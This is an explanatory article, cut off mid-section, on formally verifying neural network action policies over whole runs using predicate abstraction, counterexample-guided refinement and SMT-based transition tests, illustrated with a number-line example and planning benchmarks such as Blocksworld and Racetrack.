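# Checking neural networks over time with predicate abstraction and symbolic reasoning

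## From checking one decision to checking a whole run

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it on circuits, protocols and programs for decades. Researchers now apply it to neural networks, and most of that work checks whether a single evaluation of the network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. But a network that steers an aircraft or a robot makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so proving that it can never cause a collision requires checking the whole sequence. Predicate abstraction, a program verification technique from the 1990s, is one way to do this. It groups the possible situations by whether a few simple statements, such as "the distance is below 500 feet", hold in them. Researchers can then reason about a small number of groups instead of a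 possibly infinite number of situations.

### A network that picks actions

A policy is a function that picks an action in each state of the world. A neural network policy takes a list of numbers describing the state and outputs a score for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, as described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023).

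Between input and output sit layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The commonest choice in verification work is ReLU, max(x, 0): a negative sum becomes zero and any other sum passes through unchanged. So every neuron is either off or on, and once the on-off pattern is fixed the network is just a linear function of its input. Over all inputs it is piecewise linear, with a different linear piece for each pattern that can occur. (This describes a feed-forward network, which has no memory. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, need other treatment.)

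The best-studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a design in which 45 ReLU networks compress a very large table of advisories by a factor of 1000. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 300 neurons in each network can form up to 2^300 on-off patterns, far too many to check one at a time.

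### The single-decision check

A single-decision check needs a region of inputs and a condition on outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), which covers policies trained by trial and reward, gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The input region contains every sensor reading close to the nominal one for that situation, to allow for bounded noise. The condition is that "forward" must not have the top score. The policy violates the property if even one input in the region gives "forward" the top score. The check does not cover what happens after the robot moves.

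One way to check the property is to search for an input that violates it, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. The constraints describe the input region, the unacceptable outcome and the network. For each ReLU, they require that either the sum is negative and the output is zero, or the sum is not negative and the output equals the sum. A solution is a concrete counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds.

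The other way is bound propagation, which pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer, tracking the range of values each neuron can take. If the resulting output bounds contain no unacceptable outputs, the property holds. The bounds are usually too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both compute max(x, 0), and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it gives an output between −1 and 1. Splitting the input region at 0.5 and bounding each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Modern tools split regions systematically, a method called branch and bound. They also use bounds that are linear functions of the input, which preserve some cancellations like this one.

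Both ways can still be very slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that shows why. It turns random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. A single neuron can test this clause by computing max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. Further neurons rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input produces a particular output, so a verifier that settled every such check quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

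In practice, the tools do much better than the worst case. The strongest entrants in the 2025 competition, led by α,β-CROWN, have mostly converged on combining bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The benchmarks include networks as large as an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In tests on small reinforcement-learning policies, Marzari and colleagues also found that bound propagation outperformed exact solvers. The competition allows less than two minutes for each of its 186 ACAS Xu checks, which took from seconds to days when researchers first ran them, with some never finishing.

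A method is sound if every proof it gives is correct, even if it sometimes finds none. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. The competition also included an unsound entrant, SobolBox, which samples inputs and answers "holds" with high confidence when it finds no violation. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample under one scoring rule, and 437 under another.

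### Why acceptable decisions can add up to a crash

Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, how strong their guarantees are, and their temporal scope. Temporal scope matters most here. Step-wise methods analyse one evaluation of the policy without its environment, while multi-step methods analyse the repeated loop in which the policy acts and the environment responds. A policy can pass step-wise checks at every tested state and still fail over a run.

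The output condition is hard to write because it must specify which actions are unacceptable in which states, and an action is often unacceptable only because of where it leads. For example, accelerating 60 metres from a wall breaks no obvious rule, but the car may then be going too fast to stop in time. Small errors also accumulate. A drift of a few centimetres per step is within tolerance each time, but the total drift after a hundred steps is not. Finally, the policy's actions determine which states it encounters, so a run can reach states outside every tested region.

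A real example is ACAS Xu, where one standard single-decision property requires a turn command whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Satisfying this property does not imply that the aircraft miss each other, since that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the networks command in the following seconds. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the loop, working backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each small cell of unsafe states, they computed all states one second earlier from which the networks' advisory would lead into that cell, then repeated the step from those earlier states. The search along a path ends when no earlier states remain or when it reaches a legitimate starting position, more than 60,760 feet out.

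To make this feasible, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could answer every question about the network by running it on finitely many inputs. When the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occur in the original system without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. The single-decision results on these networks remain correct, but they don't cover whole runs.

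Reasoning about the loop takes a lot of computation, and the survey's table of tools reflects this. Only three entries cover multiple steps (a method based on Lyapunov functions, a runtime monitor, and a probabilistic method for temporal logic), and predicate abstraction is not listed. One natural approach computes an over-approximation of the states reachable after one step, uses that as the starting set for the next step, and so on. The bounds get looser as the run gets longer.

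Another approach uses a certificate to reduce the multi-step question to a one-step question. The certificate describes a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that no step leaves. No run of any length can then become unsafe, so once someone has found a certificate, only single steps need checking. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve combines a learned certificate, the policy and the dynamics of the environment into one network, so that ordinary single-decision tools can do the check. The problems are small as a result, with two to six state variables and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

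Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements. This is somewhat too strong for neural controllers of physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth year of a friendly competition for verifying such controllers in a loop with the systems they control, with four tools and 12 shared problems. But the requirements tend to cover short periods. For example, a car must keep its distance for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes, and a cart on a spring must stay within bounds for 20 seconds. The claim seems fair for policies that make discrete choices over runs with no time limit, and the lack of shared benchmarks makes it hard to compare results from different groups.

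### Runs and requirements on runs

A transition system is a set of states and the steps between them, each step labelled with an action. A run starts in a permitted starting state and follows these steps. If there is a policy, it determines the action in each state; otherwise, any permitted action may occur.

In a very small example system, the state is a whole number x from 0 to 6. The action "right" adds 2 to x and is possible only when x is at most 4. The action "left" subtracts 1 from x and is possible only when x is at least 1. Runs start with x at most 3, and every state with x at least 5 is unsafe.

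A temporal property is a statement about runs, and many such properties can be expressed with two operators. "Always P" is true of a run if P holds in every state, and "eventually P" is true if P holds in at least one. Combining them gives "always eventually P", which means that at every point of the run, P holds then or later, so in an endless run P holds infinitely often. A system satisfies a property if all its runs do.

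A safety property, such as "always x below 5", rules out something bad. If a run violates it, the finite part of the run up to the bad moment proves the violation. A liveness property, such as "eventually x equals 0", requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can prove that a liveness property is violated, because the good thing might still happen later. The counterexample has to be an endless run, which in a system with finitely many states can be a path into a loop. On the number line, for example, a run can start at 3, go left to 2, left to 1, right to 3, and repeat. This run is always safe but never reaches 0. Each of its three moves can also occur in a run that reaches 0, so no single decision is wrong in itself.

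A finite run can refute an "eventually" property that has a deadline, just as it can refute a safety property. For example, one of the ARCH problems requires a model car to reach a small target region within 10 seconds, and a run that has not reached the region by then violates the requirement.

### Three things called abstraction

The word "abstraction" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

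Abstraction often refers to the values inside a network. The interval from 0 to 1 in the bound-propagation example is an abstraction of all the numbers a neuron might produce. Competition tools use more refined shapes than intervals, such as zonotopes, which can represent how two neurons rise and fall together. The purpose is still to enclose, in one evaluation, everything the network could output for a region of inputs.

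Abstraction can also mean simplifying the network itself. This method merges neurons to make a smaller network, and chooses the new weights so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. Suppose an input a is never negative, two neurons compute max(2a, 0) and max(3a, 0), and the output is their sum, 5a. Replacing both with a single neuron that computes max(3a, 0), counted twice, gives an output of 6a. Since 6a is never less than 5a, an upper limit proved for the merged network also holds for the original.

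Predicate abstraction shrinks the state space, the set of situations in which the network acts, and leaves the network unchanged. One tool can combine these three approaches. For example, a method that groups states may well use bound propagation, with its intervals or zonotopes, to find out what the network does in each group.

### Grouping states by predicates

A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "x is at least 5". Predicate abstraction uses a few predicates and groups together the states that agree on all of them. Each group is an abstract state, identified by its list of truth values. With k predicates there are at most 2^k abstract states, even if the original system has infinitely many states.

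*Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) showed how to build the steps between the groups automatically, using the theorem prover PVS. For a given group, action and predicate, the tool tries to prove that the predicate must be true after the action, and then that it must be false. If either proof succeeds, it fixes the predicate's truth value in the successor. If neither does, the tool follows both possibilities. Both proofs may fail because both values really occur, or because the prover is too weak. Either way the result includes every real step, so a failed proof can make the result less precise but not incorrect.

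Under a second common definition, there is an abstract step from group A to group B under an action if the action leads from at least one state in A to a state in B. An SMT solver can decide this for each pair of groups. For the number line, the single predicate "x is at least 5" gives two groups and, under this definition, five steps.

| From | Action | To | A real step behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
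| x below 5 | right | x below 5 | 0 to 2 |
| x below 5 | right | x at least 5 | 3 to 5 |
| x below 5 | left | x below 5 | 1 to 0 |
| x at least 5 | left | x at least 5 | 6 to 5 |
| x at least 5 | left | x below 5 | 5 to 4 |

"Right" has no step from the upper group, because it needs x to be at most 4.

Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. Replacing each state in a real run with its group gives a run of the abstract system, because the model includes a step between two groups whenever a state in the first can step to a state in the second. So if no abstract run from a starting group reaches an unsafe group, no real run from a starting state reaches an unsafe state.

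The argument holds only if every group that contains a starting state counts as a starting group and no group mixes safe and unsafe states. The statement that defines "unsafe" must therefore be among the predicates or follow from them. The property must also be about all runs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, state the theorem for a temporal logic that allows only such properties, including "always eventually" as well as plain "always". The theorem does not cover "some run reaches the goal", because that run might exist only in the abstraction.

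### When the abstract counterexample is not real

A failed proof is less conclusive than a successful one, because an abstract run that reaches an unsafe group may match a real run or may be spurious, an artefact of the grouping.

Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so it satisfies "always eventually red". If green and yellow are grouped as "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", and the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. Every step of that abstract run matches a real step, but the real light cannot follow the whole run, because once it has gone from green to yellow, the next step would have to start at green again.

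The number line has the same flaw. The table contains a left step from the unsafe group to itself only because a real run can step from 6 to 5. The abstract system can therefore keep going left forever without leaving the unsafe group, whereas a real run that keeps going left leaves it within two steps. This creates a spurious counterexample to the claim "from an unsafe state, going left eventually leads to safety". Adding the predicate "x is at least 6" splits the unsafe group into 5 and 6, which removes the self-loop and allows the claim to be proved.

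Graf and Saidi left the choice of predicates to the user and advised starting from the conditions in the program under study. In their small example, a communication protocol, they had to prove that the receiver's list of messages equals the sender's or is one message behind. With two predicates from the program's conditions, the tool produced 5 abstract states in 68 seconds, but this was not enough for the proof. They then added a third predicate by hand, that the last message sent is the head of the sender's list. With this addition, every abstract state satisfied the requirement.

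Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates that last part. Clarke and colleagues' general version is a loop with three steps.

1. Build an initial abstraction from the conditions that occur in the program and in the property.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds, it holds for the real system, and the procedure stops. If not, test the abstract counterexample against the real system. If some real run matches it, report the run and stop.
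3. If the counterexample is spurious, split a group so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

The test in step 2 follows the real states along the abstract run. It starts with all real starting states in the first group, computes which states in the second group they can reach, then which in the third, and so on. If the set becomes empty, no real run matches the abstract one, and the place where it becomes empty shows which group contains states that need separating. That group can usually be split in many ways. The coarsest split would keep the abstraction smallest, but finding it is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues used a fast method that gives a good split rather than the best one.

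They worked with finite systems, where the loop must end because in the worst case it splits groups down to single states. In an infinite system, it can keep adding predicates forever. Their largest test was a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing checkers had failed to verify. The loop found a subtle error in the design after three refinements.

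On the number line, the safety question needs no refinement. With the one predicate "x is at least 5", the abstraction has a run that starts in the lower group and enters the unsafe one by going right. Testing this run against the real system finds the step from 3 to 5, and 3 is a permitted start. The counterexample is therefore real, so the system is unsafe and no further predicate can change that. A policy could change it, because the step from 3 to 5 occurs only if something chooses "right" at 3. Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) keeps only the steps that the policy would take, so it drops this step from the model if the policy never chooses "right" at 3.

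## Proving a neural policy safe with predicates chosen by hand

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction (PPA) and used it to prove that certain neural policies never reach an unsafe state, however long they run. The policies choose among a few discrete actions in small planning problems, such as stacking blocks. The researchers chose the predicates by hand, so their work mainly tests whether it is practical to compute the abstraction when every step depends on a neural network.

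### Keeping only the policy's steps

In this setting, a state gives each variable a whole-number value within a limited range. An action can have more than one outcome. For example, an attempt to move a block may succeed or fail. Each outcome has a guard, the condition under which it can occur, and an update, which gives the new values of the variables. The policy picks the action but not the outcome, so it is safe only if no combination of outcomes leads from a start state to an unsafe one. Guards, updates and predicates all use linear arithmetic, as in "x is at least 5" or "x is at most y".

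The policy-restricted state space contains all the original states but only the steps that the policy takes. Write T for the set of steps (s, a, s′), each leading from state s to state s′ by action a, and π(s) for the action the policy picks in s. The restricted set of steps is then

T^π = {(s, a, s′) in T such that π(s) = a}.

PPA applies predicate abstraction to T^π instead of T, so there is an abstract step from one group to another exactly when the policy takes a real step from a state in the first to a state in the second. The policy is safe if no abstract run leads from a start group to an unsafe group. A group counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, so a group that mixes safe and unsafe states can prevent PPA from proving a safe policy safe, but it cannot cause a false proof of safety.

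The number line example shows how the restriction helps. "Right" adds 2 to x and "left" subtracts 1, as long as x stays between 0 and 6. Runs start with x at most 3, and 5 and 6 are unsafe. A network with one neuron now chooses the action. Its score for "right" is ReLU(x) and its score for "left" is always 3.5, so it picks "right" when x is above 3.5, which for whole numbers means 4 or more.

The restriction leaves only four steps: 3 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 0, and 4 to 6. The network picks "left" at 0 and "right" at 5 and 6, where those actions are impossible. Vinzent and colleagues allow a policy to pick an impossible action and treat the run as ending at that point.

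With the single predicate "x is at least 5", the abstraction has two steps. One goes left and stays in the lower group, as from 1 to 0. The other goes right from the lower group to the unsafe group, and the only real step it represents is from 4 to 6. Since the lower group contains the start states, there is an abstract run from a start group to an unsafe one, and the proof fails. The counterexample is spurious because 4 shares a group with the start states, but no run from a start state reaches it.

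Adding the predicate "x is below 4" moves 4 into a group of its own.

| Group | Network's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x below 4 (all the start states) | left | stays in this group, or the run ends at 0 |
| x equal to 4 | right | x at least 5 |
| x at least 5 | right | impossible, so the run ends |

No abstract run leaves the start group, so the policy is safe for runs of any length. Ordinary predicate abstraction with the same two predicates would still fail, because the environment allows the step from 3 to 5 and only the network's choice rules it out. The second predicate was easy to find because it is the same as the start condition, but finding predicates is rarely this easy in larger problems.

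### One step, one copy of the network

To build the abstraction, a tool has to decide which abstract steps exist. Vinzent and colleagues define a transition test for two groups and one outcome of an action. The test succeeds if there is a concrete state s such that:

- s is in the first group;
- the guard holds in s, so the outcome can occur;
- the update takes s into the second group;
- the policy picks this action in s.

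A single state has to meet all four conditions. Suppose the only predicate is "x is at least 5". Going right can keep x in the lower group, as when x moves from 0 to 2, and the network picks "right" at x = 4, which is also in that group. But the network never picks "right" in a state where going right would keep x below 5, so no abstract step goes right and stays in the lower group.

The test becomes a formula for an SMT solver, with x for the value before the step and x′ for the value after it. Here is the formula for going right from "x below 4" to "x at least 5" on the number line, leaving out conditions that follow from the others:

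- range: 0 ≤ x ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 6
- first group: x < 4
- guard: x ≤ 4
- update: x′ = x + 2
- second group: x′ ≥ 5
- neuron: z = x, and r = z if z ≥ 0, otherwise r = 0
- choice: r > 3.5

The last two lines rule out the solution x = 3. With them, x would have to be a whole number between 3.5 and 4, so there is no solution and no abstract step.

A larger network adds more lines of the same kind. In the technical report of the same name, Vinzent and colleagues give the encoding for a feed-forward ReLU network of any size. Each hidden neuron has two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. One constraint sets the sum equal to the weighted outputs of the previous layer plus the neuron's constant. Another sets the output equal to the sum if the sum is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. Neurons in the output layer have only the sum. The final constraints require the chosen action's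 score to be strictly higher than every other score. (A state in which two actions tie for the top score therefore passes the test for neither, so strictly speaking the proofs assume that exact ties do not occur. Ties should be rare with trained weights.)

The formula is hard because the "otherwise" in each hidden neuron splits the problem into two cases. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 such splits.

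Bounded model checking, a standard alternative, needs far more splits. It encodes a whole run in one formula and searches for a path of L steps from a start state to an unsafe state. The network chooses an action at each step, so the formula contains L copies of it. For ten steps of the 64-neuron network, that is 1,280 splits in a single formula. If no such path exists, the tool extends the formula by a step and tries again, so it only ever rules out unsafe runs up to the length it has checked. Vinzent's dissertation abstract contrasts checking individual transitions with solving one monolithic encoding, which takes more computation with each added step.

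PPA solves many separate problems, each with one copy of the network, and together the answers cover runs of any length. However, steps that are individually real may not join up into a real run, which is how the state x = 4 made the first proof fail.

### Making the tests affordable

Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, was too slow on the tests even with a single copy of the network. The version that sent every test straight to Z3 built the abstraction in only a few of the smallest cases.

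The number of tests is also a problem, because a step could in principle lead to a group with any combination of truth values. The tool fills in the truth values one predicate at a time and backtracks when it hits a contradiction, using small checks without the network to prune the search. For example, if x is below 4, going left keeps it below 4 and "x is at least 5" must be false, so only one successor is possible. The tool runs the slow tests with the network only on the combinations that remain. Vinzent and colleagues then add four speed-ups.

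An abstract step can exist only if some weaker conditions hold. These conditions take less computation to check, and if one fails, the tool can skip the full test. The tool can check whether the step exists when the network is ignored, whether the guard holds anywhere in the first group, whether the network picks the action anywhere in that group, and whether it picks the action in a state where the guard holds. On the number line, the network never picks "right" while x is below 4, so checking this once replaces three separate tests, one for going right into each of the three groups.

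The checks that leave out the network never hurt performance. Those that include it tended to save time when there were many predicates and lose time when there were few. Fewer predicates make larger groups of states, and checking a larger group takes longer and rules out less. Vinzent and colleagues did not use the checks that include the network in their main experiments.

**Treating integers as reals.** Marabou is an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, which Marzari and colleagues list among the sound and complete tools for single-decision checks. It works with real numbers, whereas the state variables here are whole numbers. The tool therefore drops the whole-number requirement and gives the relaxed test to Marabou first. If no real solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either, and the step is ruled out. If Marabou does find a solution, it may be an artefact of the relaxation.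 On the number line, x = 3.7 is below 4, the network picks "right" there, and the step leads to 5.7, so the relaxed test finds a dangerous step that no actual state can take. (Rewriting "x below 4" as "x at most 3" would fix this particular case, but a network can also change its choice between two neighbouring whole numbers in the middle of a group.)

**Fixing ReLU cases.** When the relaxed test succeeds, an exact test has to follow. Marabou makes the exact test easier by computing bounds on each neuron's weighted sum during the relaxed test. If a sum cannot be negative anywhere in the group, the neuron's output equals the sum, and if it cannot be positive, the output is 0. Either way, the tool can replace the two-case constraint with a plain equation before it calls Z3. The neuron on the number line always falls under the first case, since x is never negative.

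**Branch and bound.** The last speed-up removes Z3 from every test that involves the network. If Marabou's solution consists of whole numbers, it also solves the exact test. Otherwise the tool picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches, rounding the value down to get an upper bound in one and up to get a lower bound in the other. For x = 3.7, one branch adds x ≤ 3, where the score for "right" is at most 3 and cannot exceed 3.5. The other adds x ≥ 4, which contradicts x < 4. Neither branch has a solution, so the abstract step does not exist. The splitting must end because every variable has a limited range.

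This last change, having Marabou handle all the network tests, mattered most because it made the method practical. Putting Marabou in front of Z3 had helped a lot but left the method slow, and fixing ReLU cases had given a further substantial gain on some problems. Vinzent and colleagues also tried a version that stops after the relaxed test and keeps every step that Marabou cannot rule out. This version is still sound, since it can only add steps. It was only slightly faster than branch and bound, so making the test exact added little time.

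### Four planning problems

The experiments use four planning problems, three of them with actions that can fail or with other changes to suit the purpose.

- In Racetrack, a car drives on a small grid map from one of 1,000 randomly chosen start states, and crashing into a wall is unsafe. Moves always succeed, because if they could all fail, a crash would always be possible.
- In Blocksworld, the policy restacks 6 or 8 blocks. The limit on blocks lying on the table is one less than the total, so the unsafe states are those with every block on the table. There are 202 start states for 6 blocks and 4,139 for 8.
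- SlidingTiles is the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. One randomly selected tile must never occupy one randomly selected position. There are 4,900 start states.
- In Transport, a truck carries 15 packages along a road with 10 locations and must not cross a bridge with more than one package on board. There are more than 11.7 million start states.

In Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, a move may fail, and each failure raises a cost counter for the block or tile. Some of the networks take these counters as inputs (cost-aware) and others do not (cost-ignoring).

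Vinzent and colleagues trained three networks for each problem by deep Q-learning, a standard form of learning by trial and reward. They rewarded reaching the goal and penalized unsafe states. Each network has two hidden layers, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Every verification run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

Each predicate compares one variable with a threshold, as in "x is at least 5". The researchers started with a few predicates and kept adding thresholds halfway between existing ones until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable. At that point each group contains a single state, so the abstraction is exact but no longer reduces the number of states.

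In Blocksworld, the method proved every start group safe once it had all the predicates that do not concern costs. In SlidingTiles, it proved 4,839 of the 4,900 start groups safe with the same kinds of predicates, and many of them needed fewer. Some of the other 61 are probably real failures, since bounded model checking found a two-step unsafe run for one of the 8-puzzle networks. In Racetrack, the method proved nothing until the abstraction was exact. A plausible reason is that a difference of one grid cell or one unit of speed can determine whether a car hits the wall, so nearly every group of neighbouring states includes some that lead to a crash and some that don't.

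The Blocksworld result holds, but it is weaker evidence for abstraction than it might seem. With all the non-cost predicates in place, the groups distinguish every arrangement of the blocks and merge only states that differ in their cost counters. This still reduces the work for cost-aware networks, which take the counters as inputs, because one proof covers every combination of counter values. For cost-ignoring networks, a modeller could have left the counters out altogether. The predicates also explain little about why the policy is safe. On the number line, "x is below 4" explains the policy's safety because the policy goes left in all those states. A complete list of thresholds for the position of every block provides no comparable reason, and the proof amounts to an exhaustive check of arrangements.

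### Enumeration and bounded model checking

Vinzent and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One, explicit enumeration, runs the policy from every start state and follows all the outcomes. It settled each Racetrack network in less than a second, so predicates weren't needed on the one problem where they failed. It ran out of memory on every other problem.

Bounded model checking was good at finding short unsafe runs but of little use otherwise. The table lists its results for the networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, in that order.

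| Problem | Steps in shortest unsafe run found | Longest run length checked in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | none found | 6, 5, 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | none found | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 2, none, none | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | none found | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, none | 2, 1, 0 |

A zero means the tool did not finish checking even single steps. On the 32-neuron Transport network, the tool took 20,548 seconds, nearly six hours, to find a one-step unsafe run.

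A policy can be unsafe even when the result is "none found". *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) reports later runs on these problems with networks of the same sizes, using a version of PPA that finds its own predicates. This version showed that all three Transport networks were unsafe in half a second or less, and that the 16-neuron cost-aware 8-puzzle network was unsafe in about 40 minutes.

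The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers implemented both competitors themselves because no established tools or benchmarks existed for this kind of problem. They left out some approaches, such as propagating sets of reachable states, which they considered too hard to adapt. PPA also received predicates chosen by people who knew which variables mattered for safety. Still, better engineering seems unlikely to make explicit enumeration practical on a problem with millions of start states and actions that can fail.

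### Why a fixed policy can make verification cheaper

Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the policy and follows every possible action. PPA adds a neural network to every test, which makes verification slower than ordinary predicate abstraction when there are few predicates, but PPA was often faster when there were many.

This is because the policy picks one action in each state, so far fewer groups are reachable. On the number line with both predicates, ordinary predicate abstraction starts from "x below 4", soon reaches all three groups, and has to work out the steps from each. PPA never leaves the first group, so it does no work on the other two. In larger problems, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of predicates, and a policy that stays in a small part of the state space avoids most of that growth. The tool gets this benefit only because it builds just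 the part of the abstraction that is reachable from the start groups.

Each test also takes less computation as the predicates become finer. A coarse group covers a large region of the network's inputs, over which many ReLUs can be either on or off, whereas in a small group most ReLUs are fixed in one state. The effect was clearest in Transport, where PPA was extremely slow with few predicates but closed the gap to ordinary predicate abstraction as their number rose. In Racetrack, PPA was slower up to a medium-sized set of predicates and faster beyond that. In Blocksworld, the number of reachable groups already began to fall near the middle of the range of predicate-set sizes.

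PPA outperforms standard predicate abstraction only on the larger predicate sets, though Mazouni and colleagues summarise the result without this limit. Vinzent and colleagues add that the advantage depends on the networks being small. The two methods are also used to prove different things. Standard predicate abstraction is used to try to prove that no choice of actions is ever unsafe, which is false of most interesting systems, including the number line.

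### What the method requires

PPA needs a complete formal model of the environment, with a guard and an update for every outcome. Methods that check whole runs commonly need such a model. Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of verification becomes a reachability problem when the dynamics are known or can be approximated conservatively. The proof holds for that model. In the Racetrack model, for example, a move is a crash only if it ends in a wall, so a car that passes through a wall and lands on the track beyond it counts as safe. Vinzent and colleagues chose this simplification because checking the whole path of each move would have made the model much more complicated.

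The method also needs access to the network's weights, and the speed-ups described above rely on ReLU. But the general scheme works with any type of policy if a solver can handle the transition test. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues replaced Marabou with Veritas, a tool for reasoning about sums of decision trees, and trained such trees to imitate neural policies. The trees performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. For someone who needs a proof but doesn't specifically need a neural network, trees look like the better choice, at least on problems of this size. Jain and colleagues also applied PPA to a simple robot with real-valued state variables, so the restriction to whole numbers is not fundamental.

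Network size is a harder limit to overcome. In Vinzent and Hoffmann's later runs, proving the cost-ignoring networks for 6 blocks safe took 98 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, 68 with 32 and 613 with 64. For the cost-aware networks on the same problem, the proof took 7,374 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 25,019 with 32, and did not finish within 12 hours with 64. Among the cost-ignoring networks for 8 blocks, only the proof for the 16-neuron network finished. These networks are tiny compared with those used in single-decision checks, where tools can now handle some networks with millions of parameters.

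Another problem is that a policy can be safe because it gets stuck. On the number line, the network moves to 0, picks "left" there, and the run ends. A common remedy is applicability filtering, which makes the policy choose the highest-scoring action among those possible in the current state. The 2022 method could not handle this with a reasonable amount of computation, because filtering complicates the condition on scores. Every other action must now either score lower than the chosen action or be impossible in that state, and the condition for being impossible can itself involve many guards.

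Vinzent and Hoffmann added this filtering and sped up the resulting tests by up to three orders of magnitude, though filtering remained slow in Blocksworld, where four fewer networks finished than without it. Filtering can also change the verdict, as it did for the 32-neuron cost-ignoring network for the 8-puzzle, which is safe without filtering and unsafe with it. The proof without filtering was correct, but the policy avoided the forbidden position only because it stalled on the way there. For the number-line policy, the same two predicates still prove safety with filtering. At 0 the policy now has to go right, which leads to 2, and from there it goes left again, so it circles below 4 forever.

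Finally, someone has to supply the predicates. Mazouni and colleagues consider this the more important limitation because it makes verification considerably more work. Vinzent and colleagues worked around it by testing a series of increasingly large predicate sets, up to the one that makes the abstraction exact, using some judgement about which variables to refine first. This is enough to measure how the method scales, but it is a poor way to verify a new system, where nobody knows in advance which thresholds matter and some may come from the network's weights and not appear in the problem description.

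## Finding the predicates automatically from failed proofs

A failed proof can show where the abstraction is too coarse. On the number line, the proof with the single predicate "x is at least 5" failed because 4 was in the same group as the start states. Adding a predicate that put 4 in a group of its own fixed the problem. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates this kind of diagnosis, so nobody has to supply predicates by hand.

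The algorithm runs PPA inside the CEGAR loop that Clarke and colleagues used for hardware. It starts with no predicates and adds some after each inconclusive round. The new problem is what to do when an abstract unsafe path fails the test against the real system because of the neural network's decision.

### Impossible steps and unwanted choices

Suppose the test has followed an abstract path as far as a real state s, and the next abstract step takes the action "right" into another group. That step exists because the transition test found a witness, a state in the same group as s where the policy picks "right" and that action leads into the other group. But the witness may be a different state from s.

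The step may be impossible from s because no effect of "right" there leads to the required group. This is the ordinary spuriousness of the traffic light example, and it does not depend on the network. Or the step may be possible, but the network picks a different action in s. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness, and it arises only when the abstraction includes a policy.

The number line can produce either, depending on how far "right" moves. Here "right" adds 2 to x, so a run that starts at 3 could move right to 5, which is unsafe. The network goes left at 3, which prevents this. The witness for the abstract step is 4, where the network goes right. If "right" added only 1, no start state could reach 5 in one step, and the same abstract path would fail whatever the network did.

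### Carrying a condition back along the path

Both kinds of repair rely on weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a statement is the condition that must hold before a step for the statement to hold after it. When the step is a linear update, we can find it by substitution. "Right" replaces x with x + 2, so the weakest precondition of "x is at least 5" is x + 2 ≥ 5, or "x is at least 3". For two steps to the right, it is "x is at least 1".

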